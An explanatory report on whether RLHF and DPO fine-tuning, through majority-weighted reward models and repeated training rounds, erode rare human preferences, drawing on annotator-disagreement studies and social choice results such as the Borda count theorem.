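# How majority-weighted fine-tuning erodes rare preferences over successive training rounds

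## Training on human comparisons and the claim of compounding loss

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. After a long initial training on general text, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers in ways people like. In much of this fine-tuning, people compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training then makes similar answers more probable. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People's choices differ, and critics worry that the method favours whatever most people pick.

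A stronger claim is that repeated training compounds the loss of rare preferences. Developers rarely train on comparisons just once; the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLHF "an ongoing post-training process rather than a one-time algorithm". If each round starts from the result of the last and shifts the model further toward majority preferences, a preference that few people hold might become rarer in the model's answers and eventually disappear. The claim has several steps, any of which can fail, and some depend on training details that differ between developers.

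Suppose that people compare two answers to a question, that 70% prefer A and 30% prefer B, and that the 30% would choose B again tomorrow. The 30% have a minority preference. If their share were even smaller, the preference would be rare. A labelling mistake is different because the same person would not repeat it on a second look.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early version of the procedure, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The model then produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and an annotator (a person who compares or rates model answers for training) ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

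These comparisons train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers usually fit it under the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of one answer being chosen over another equal the difference of their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

In the example, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so a well-fitted reward model scores A about 0.85 higher than B. Only this gap affects the model's predictions, so adding ten points to both scores changes none of them. The 70/30 split can be computed from the gap, but not how preferences differ between people. The gap is the same if 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B, or if everyone chooses A seven times in ten.

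Real data usually have fewer labels per comparison than the example. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases, so the 30% appear as scattered choices across many prompts, and the reward model has to infer the split from similarities among those prompts. Developers may also filter out weak preferences. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and the team trained only on the top two levels, so a mild preference for B would not enter the training data.

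The last step changes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over answers, one for each prompt. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, commonly the model before this step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The KL weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model, and its reciprocal η = 1/β is the update strength. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps the answers varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto one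 high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y an answer, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π\*. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

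For two answers, the formula makes the new odds of A against B equal to the reference model's odds multiplied by (0.7/0.3) raised to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result from the share of people who prefer each answer. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy gives A 70% and B 30%, matching the population's preferences. Slocum and colleagues say developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which would give A far more than 70% in this example.

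The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation. Actual runs may stop before reaching it. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's team ran 200 to 400 steps of reinforcement learning and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the closed form for the reward. The score gap between two answers is then β times the gap between their values of log(π/π_ref). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula lets developers train the policy directly on the annotators' choices, with the same theoretical optimum and no separate reward model.

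### What carries over between rounds

A round is one cycle of generating answers, collecting judgments and training on them. "Repeated training" covers several procedures, not just putting one model through this cycle many times, and they differ in what carries over from one round to the next.

In many pipelines, a new round does not start from the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) produced by the previous round, so whatever A gained in the first round is not already in the weights when the second begins. Anthropic's researchers retrained a new model at each iteration in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Llama 3 went through six rounds, and the team fine-tuned pre-trained checkpoints, which are models not yet trained on any human comparisons. In *Expanding on sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI similarly says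 that for each update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it starts from a pre-trained base model and does new post-training.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares "periodic" and "online" RLHF, both of which train repeatedly on human preferences. Periodic RLHF collects 400 batches of comparisons, with 64 prompts per batch, on answers from the latest policy. It then retrains the reward model and policy from their initial weights on all the data collected so far. Online RLHF updates the existing reward model and policy after every batch, so each update starts from the weights left by the previous one.

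A model trained from fresh weights can still inherit a great deal from earlier rounds through its data. Anthropic's team mixed new comparisons with old ones, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to open-source practice, adds each round's comparisons to all the earlier ones. Llama 3's reward model was trained on every comparison available, while its DPO training used mainly the newest batches. Old data matter to the 30% because their earlier choices of B still count in training.

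Up to the third RLHF version of Llama 2, the team fine-tuned each version only on answers from the one before. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem. The case is only an analogy for losing rare preferences, because rhyming is a skill and not a minority preference.

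Loss can also compound through the answers that annotators compare. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from models trained only to imitate the contractors' demonstrations, with a smaller part from models already trained by reinforcement learning. The on-policy share, λ, is the fraction of compared answers that the current model wrote. When λ is high, people choose mostly between the current model's answers, and their choices train the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this as a feedback loop. In 2022, Anthropic's team recognized the danger that RLHF, which tends to lower a model's entropy (the spread of its answers), would narrow the data collected in the next round. As a partial remedy, they gave annotators several versions of the model at once. Llama 3's annotators similarly compared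 answers from two different models.

The reference model can stay fixed or change between rounds. Gauthier and colleagues keep it fixed in their theory but note that practical algorithms may use the previous round's policy instead. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges the current policy with past ones to form the reference. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) describe the whole range with the refresh share α, which runs from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference replaced every round. Accumulation depends heavily on α.

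Finally, the annotators may be the same people in each round, new people, or simulated. In the *TPMM-DPO* experiments, a fixed reward model scores the answers, and the researchers then flip some labels at random to imitate noise. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to rank the answers. Asghari and colleagues simulate people with a large reward model that turns two scores into a probability and draws a choice from it, so a 70/30 split becomes a 30% chance of choosing B in each comparison. None of these set-ups includes a group that consistently prefers B, so their results can show how a repeated procedure behaves but cannot directly show what it does to a minority of people.

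### The argument in five premises

The claim of compounding loss can now be put as an argument:

1. Disagreement is real. The people who choose B have a stable preference and are not making mistakes. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a figure that leaves room for both.
2. The reward model reduces the disagreement to one ranking. Each answer gets one score, so A stands above B whoever is asking.
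3. One round gives the majority more than its share. After training, the policy answers A more than 70% of the time.
4. The next round builds on that output, by way of the weights, the reference model or the answers put up for comparison.
5. Nothing restores what was lost. No old data, fixed reference or outside source of answers brings B back.

If all five conditions hold, erosion occurs, meaning the probability of the answers a minority prefers falls from round to round until it is below that minority's share.

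The first three premises imply a bias, but not one that grows over successive rounds. If a developer starts every round from the same base model, with the same reference and the same comparisons, the closed form gives the same policy every time. B may be badly underrepresented in that policy, but no worse in the tenth round than in the first. Compounding also requires the fourth and fifth premises, which vary most between pipelines. If the first premise fails, the bias is of little concern, because amplifying the majority is then a sensible way to average out errors.

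*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) states the compounding claim in nearly its pure form. It studies curation, the selection of some of a model's outputs, by preference, as training data for the next model. The model's owner selects outputs, the model trains on them, the public selects from what the new model produces, and the cycle repeats. When owner and public share the same favourites, the probability of everything else shrinks exponentially. However, the proof assumes much of what is in dispute. It assumes that each new model reproduces the selected outputs exactly and that the original data shrink to a vanishing fraction of the whole. Together, these assumptions nearly amount to the fourth and fifth premises. The proof also gives the public a single reward function, which averages away a 70/30 split within the public before the loop begins.

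That model also assumes fixed tastes. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes repeated preference training as a plausible way for a trait to keep growing stronger, but adds that users may stop preferring the trait once it becomes extreme, which would slow its growth. Chen and colleagues treat the strength of the loop as something developers set through α, β and λ, and warn that "minor design choices can compound across rounds".

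### Underrepresented, absent, or unavailable on request

"Loss" can mean three different things here. The first is underrepresentation, where the model gives B in, say, 10% of its answers although 30% of people prefer it. Matching the population's shares is a reasonable standard for questions of taste and value, but a poor one for questions of fact. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with support for four policies at 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and suggest that a model should ideally reflect that range. Rafailov and colleagues give the contrasting example of a misconception that half of people believe, which nobody wants the model to assert half of the time.

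B is absent from the outputs if it is too improbable to turn up in practice. Under the closed form, its probability is exactly zero only if the reference model's was already zero, since the exponential of a finite reward is always positive. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model gives one answer zero probability and no reward can raise it. Otherwise, whether an improbable answer appears depends on how many answers are sampled. InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,000 prompts with at most nine answers each, fewer than 300,000 answers in all. A kind of answer with a probability of one in a million would most likely not have appeared among them.

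The third possibility is that the model can no longer produce B when a user asks for it. The policy is a different distribution for every prompt, so a model may answer the plain question with A every time and still write a good B on request. Llama 2's trouble with rhyme was closer to this third kind, because users might ask for rhyme outright. Much of the mathematics of compounding cannot show whether the same happens to minority preferences. Chen and colleagues, for instance, fix a single prompt and follow the probabilities of its answers, so a proof that B's probability there tends to zero does not establish what the model does when someone asks for B by name.

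## Annotator disagreement: rare preference or noise

The argument for compounding loss starts from the premise that the 30% who chose B would choose it again. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators disagreed in roughly a quarter of comparisons, but the reason for their disagreement can't be determined from that figure.

An annotator may vote for B for at least four reasons. The annotator may have made a mistake, for example by overlooking a false statement. The task may be ambiguous, so that one person reads "more helpful" as "more informative" and another as "more supportive". The annotator may have had no prior opinion and made one up on the spot, in which case a different wording might have produced a vote for A. Or the annotator may have a stable preference for answers like B. This report uses "erosion" only for the loss of stable preferences.

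Machine learning researchers long treated all dissent as noise. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from real differences of view, subjectivity or several plausible answers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research that separates the possibilities. For one item, one annotator and one occasion:

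label = true value + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + momentary noise

A difficult item can mislead everyone. An annotator's tendency persists from one occasion to the next, so someone without medical knowledge may get the same health claim wrong twice. Tiredness or distraction can cause momentary noise. This version assumes one true value per item, so a stable preference for B counts as an error. Chew and colleagues therefore add a version for subjective tasks, in which the true value can differ between annotators.

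### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studies annotator disagreement over chatbot answers, mostly to requests from real users, in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether one was significantly better, one was slightly better, or the two were tied. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

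Earlier public releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 gave only one combined label per pair, and the HelpSteer2 release also left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and published the individual labels. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators favoured opposite answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

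Strong opposition, where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, was less common. In the test data, it occurred in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

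| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
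| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of annotator disagreements involve individual taste or an underspecified request. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Neither answer is wrong, but one is 356 words long and the other is 53.

This is good evidence that overlooked errors do not explain most dissent. It is weaker evidence of stable preferences, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, not from the annotators. Someone who chose at random between the two necklace answers would also have added a case to the "length" category. Sorting examples into the categories also took judgment. When three of the researchers sorted new examples independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).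 Checking whether the same annotators keep choosing the shorter answer would be a more direct test. MultiPref's 189 annotators labelled an average of about 225 examples each, which is enough to look for such a habit.

### How reward models treat divided pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70/30 split should produce a modest score gap, and near-unanimous agreement should produce a much larger one. To test whether trained reward models behave this way, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and recorded the probability each assigned to the answer it scored higher. If a model's scores reflected an even split, that probability would be near 0.5.

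Models trained on majority labels from MultiPref had an average confidence of 0.79 on pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice and 0.80 on diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 0.75 and 0.72. The researchers then trained on every annotator's label separately, which kept the dissenting votes in the data. Confidence fell overall, but the models still barely distinguished the two kinds of pair, with averages of 0.67 and 0.66 on MultiPref and 0.72 and 0.68 on HelpSteer2.

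The size of the score gap was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing pairs that annotators strongly disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Two much larger reward models from other developers, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did no better on MultiPref, so the small size of the first models probably does not explain the result. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better.

Language models used as judges, which increasingly replace annotators, also fail to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of those on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time.

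Training on such scores pushes a policy toward A about equally hard whether nobody prefers B or a large minority does. The test does not depend on why the minority chose B, so it supports the argument's second premise, that the reward model flattens disagreement, more than the first.

### Disagreement about harm

Disagreements about harmful language are closer to disagreements about values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reanalyses HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was offensive or hate speech.

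Muhumuza and colleagues take this concentration as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hate in different places. The concentration is suggestive but not large, since a third of disputes would fall there if they were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. Noise could also produce some of the same pattern, because an annotator who misjudges how severe a post is will tend to choose a neighbouring category.

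Better evidence comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. If dissenters had misread the posts, they should have highlighted different words from the others. But in 58% of cases where two annotators chose different labels, more than half of the words that either highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. On average, the highlights of annotators who disagreed about the label overlapped about as much as those of annotators who agreed.

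So misreading probably does not explain most of these disputes. But an annotator could read a post carefully and still have no settled view of where offence becomes hate. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to distinguish noise from real differences in where annotators draw that line.

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier on the majority labels to see how well it captured dissenting views. On disputed posts, its prediction matched a dissenting annotator only 29% of the time. When it disagreed with the majority label on a post at the hate/offensive boundary, its confidence still averaged 71%. Training on vote proportions raised the match with dissenters only to 31%. They tested text classifiers, not reward models, and present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

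Disagreement was even more common in a study of cyberbullying. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, examined 9,553 abusive Instagram comments, each rated for severity by five annotators. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. Under majority voting, a comment that three people call moderate and two call severe gets the same label as one that all five call moderate.

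The annotators had a rubric with examples, so Bisharat and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the subjectivity of the task. But their figures do not rule out noise. Agreement about severity was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and annotators who were partly guessing would also produce a low value. The dataset does not record which annotator gave which label, so researchers cannot check whether the same people kept choosing "severe".

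Two earlier datasets keep more information about the annotators. DICES (2023) covers the safety of chatbot conversations. It records raters' demographics and uses a graduated safety scale so that researchers can study how different ways of combining ratings change the result. PRISM (2024) contains people's scores out of 100 for chatbot answers, and links each person's scores to one another and to their personal characteristics.

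Details about annotators can show whether dissent follows group lines, but this depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxicity. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, demographic traits do not consistently explain differences. Even where groups differ on average, a person's group does not establish what that person prefers.

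### The objection that many labels record no preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that before deciding how to combine people's preferences, developers should check whether the labels record preferences at all.

Their argument draws on decades of behavioural research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". Experiments have also found that people make up preferences as they answer, and that they choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". If labels for B are like this, a reward model that ignores them is not unfair to a minority.

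Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, an AI training dataset, in which one person had scored the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view.

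These cases show that some labels are close to meaningless, but not that most are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for inconsistency and acknowledge that the sample therefore cannot show how often people are inconsistent. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, other pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as made up on the spot and one as unsettled.

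The broader count for PRISM contains 136 pairs of similar exchanges to which the same person gave conflicting scores, but the answer was the same in only 65 of them. The other 71 are weaker evidence because people may reasonably give different scores to different answers.

The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Wording clearly affected the ratings, although most changed little. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

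Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The filter compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the variation in random samples of the same person's ratings. A high ratio of the first to the second counted as inconsistency. The filter did not use repeated ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest.

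Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the combined judgment toward leniency, but prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates a question about avoiding self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as dangerous has a coherent view but varied ratings, while someone who rates everything about self-harm near 100 will look consistent. The filter may therefore have removed a lenient minority along with the noise, and the 18.6% figure doesn't measure how much of each it removed. If the leniency was a stable preference, this kind of cleaning would erase a minority view before training began.

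Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of two concrete answers probably reflect stable preferences, especially where one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

### What asking the same person twice can settle

Repeating a question is the most direct way to separate a lasting tendency from momentary noise. With one label per person, the two are indistinguishable. To see what a repeat adds, let p be a person's probability of choosing B, let m be its average across people, and suppose that nobody remembers their first answer. Then:

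chance that two different people agree = m² + (1 − m)²

chance that one person agrees with their earlier choice = m² + (1 − m)² + 2 × (variance of p across people)

In the 70/30 example, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time, whether 30% of people always choose B or everyone chooses B 30% of the time. Asking each person the same question again distinguishes the two cases, because people repeat their own choice 100% of the time in the first and 58% in the second. The larger the gap between self-agreement and agreement with others, the more people differ in their stable preferences.

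Asking the same annotator a question twice is especially useful when a preference is rare. Suppose that 5% of annotators prefer B and that everyone picks the wrong answer by mistake one time in ten. Then 4.5% of all labels are sincere votes for B and 9.5% are mistakes by people who prefer A, so about two thirds of the votes for B are mistakes. If an annotator chooses B twice and mistakes are independent, the chance that they really prefer B rises from about one third to 81%. With a 30% minority, about four fifths of single votes for B would already be sincere.

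Few preference datasets include repeat judgments by the same annotator, and the results so far are mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This somewhat supports the Llama 3 team's decision to train only on stronger preferences.

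The memory study's 68% self-agreement looks low, but it is hard to compare with the agreement between different annotators in earlier work, which *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) puts at 73–77% for summaries and 63% for helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The comparison matters because if people agree with themselves no more than with others, there is little room for stable minorities. However, the studies used different material, and nobody else judged the pairs in the memory study, which also counted a switch to "about the same" as a change. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

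Annotators were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they rated on a five-point scale how similar two answers were. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, their scores changed by a third of a point or less on average. But different annotators' ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only 0.45. This suggests stable differences between people, though the ratings measured perceived similarity, not preference. In research that Xu and Jurgens cite, annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four other language tasks.

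Asking annotators to repeat a judgment doesn't always separate a real preference from noise. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the order changes. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, and someone with a real preference may change their mind. Repeats also can't expose an ambiguous task, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews and comparisons across groups for that problem.

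Basic checks are inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add about $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator.

### Tastes, values and small groups

Most of the recorded disagreement over chatbot answers concerns style. Length is the most common cause in both of the datasets Zhang and colleagues studied, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Their HelpSteer2 sample had no disputes about safety. MultiPref has some, including one over acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, but its largest category involving refusals compares one refusal with another, where people may differ only about tone. A lasting preference for short answers is still a preference, and a model can fail the people who have it, but we can learn little from it about how moral or political minorities fare.

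The studies of hate speech and cyberbullying deal with more serious questions, but their participants classified text that others wrote instead of choosing between answers they might receive. The studies also lack the repeated judgments that would show whether a dissenter's view is stable. Converse found unstable answers to political questions, which is a reason not to assume stability here. The first premise therefore has better support for ordinary tastes than for moral and political views, where losing the minority's view is most worrying.

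Very small groups are hard to study even with good questions. If 2% of people held some view and MultiPref's 189 annotators were a random sample, about four of them would hold it. With four annotators per pair, more than 90% of pairs would have no label from anyone who held that view.

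## Which voting rule a reward model applies

The argument's second premise is that a reward model turns everyone's choices into one ranking. Any method that does this is a voting rule, even if its designers never thought of it as one. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision, have compared such rules since the 18th century. Their results define "majority-weighted" precisely and show when the majority wins.

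### Majority labels and individual labels

When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, developers can take a vote and keep only the winning label, or they can keep every label. In the 70/30 example, keeping only the winning label produces data in which A always beats B. A larger score gap always fits such data slightly better, so the gap keeps growing until something else in training, such as early stopping, limits it. Keeping every label gives the gap of 0.85 calculated earlier, and the 30% who chose B help to determine its size.

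Many prominent developers label the preferred answer in each pair by majority vote, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). If the reward model can give each answer any score, training on these labels ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each one beats in a majority vote, whether it wins with 51% of the vote or 99%.

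Training on every label leads to a different rule, the Borda count. Each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it, and the answer with the most points wins. An answer that 99% of voters prefer to another earns almost twice as many points from that comparison as one that 51% prefer.

### The Borda theorem

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to a mixed population ranks answers by Borda count. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

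Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b. The Borda count of a, scaled between 0 and 1, is the average of p(a, b) over all answers b. The theorem is that a gets a higher score than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

The proof looks at the scores that fit the data best. At that point, no small change to any one score can improve the fit. For the Bradley-Terry model, this means that every answer a satisfies

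sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of winning with a score gap of x. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The fitted model therefore gets each answer's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins against every opponent, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

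Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who studied tournament results in 1929. They also give a version of the theorem that does not require uniform sampling. If developers draw both answers in a pair independently from some other distribution, the fitted scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating a common answer counts for more than beating a rare one.

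Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters to score every answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the answers cannot implement Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe how such a model can also rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees on which is better, because one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons and other pairs may influence the fit more.

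Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small synthetic test, in which the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility, the average benefit people would get from each option. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on comparisons that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for a model trained on both sets with nothing to indicate which was which. The last result shows that a real reward model can blend two conflicting sets of labels, but ways of averaging them other than the Borda count could also give a figure in between.

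### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how Borda count can override a majority. Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. A first place is worth two points and a second place one, so red wins with seven points to blue's six, even though three of the five people rank blue first.

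| Measure | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (points) | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Copeland rule (majority votes won) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of first choices | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Three of the five people like blue best, so it would beat either other colour in a head-to-head vote. But red has the most points, because the blue voters all rank red second and the red voters rank blue last.

If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these rankings, red scores about 0.30 above blue and 1.55 above green. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do, and that 82% prefer red to green, although everyone does. The two errors cancel, so red's predicted total across both contests is correct.

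Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They simulated 2,048 comparisons by people with these preferences, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and used it to train a policy to name its favourite colour. The policy named red almost every time. When they repeated the experiment without green, it named blue almost every time. The experiment used one prompt with three one-word answers, which is far from ordinary chatbot training, but it shows that the reversal can happen in a neural network as well as in theory.

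With only two answers, Borda count gives the same result as majority rule. Each answer's score depends only on the share of people who prefer it to the other, so the answer that more than half prefer scores higher. "Majority-weighted" therefore accurately describes the 70/30 example. But with three or more answers, a reward model trained on every label can rank the majority's favourite below a minority's favourite.

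The result also depends on which answers people compare. In the five-voter example, let g be green's share of the answers drawn for comparison. Red's weighted Borda count exceeds blue's by 0.5g − 0.1, so red wins only if green, which is nobody's favourite, makes up more than a fifth of the answers. In RLHF, a language model usually writes the answers, so what it tends to write affects which answer wins.

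Borda count can also reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. If the three blue voters claimed to prefer green to red, red would fall to 4 points, green would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6.

Borda count usually does little for a rare preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's rankings. If 5% of people rank an answer first out of many and everyone else ranks it last, its count is about 0.05, close to the bottom. If everyone else ranks it in the middle, its count is about 0.525, slightly above the average of 0.5. The count depends far more on how everyone else ranks the minority's favourite than on how many people love it. Halpern and colleagues mention a similar classic criticism, that Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

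### When a few people care a lot

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income students.

Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit each from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average. But the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives that answer the lower score.

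More comparisons of this kind cannot fix the problem. Suppose half of users gain 3 units from an answer and the other half lose 1. In a second case, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3. The answer is good on average in the first case and bad in the second, but users split 50/50 on it in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons. They also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

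Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

A method's distortion is the value of this ratio for the population it serves worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average benefit it could have had.

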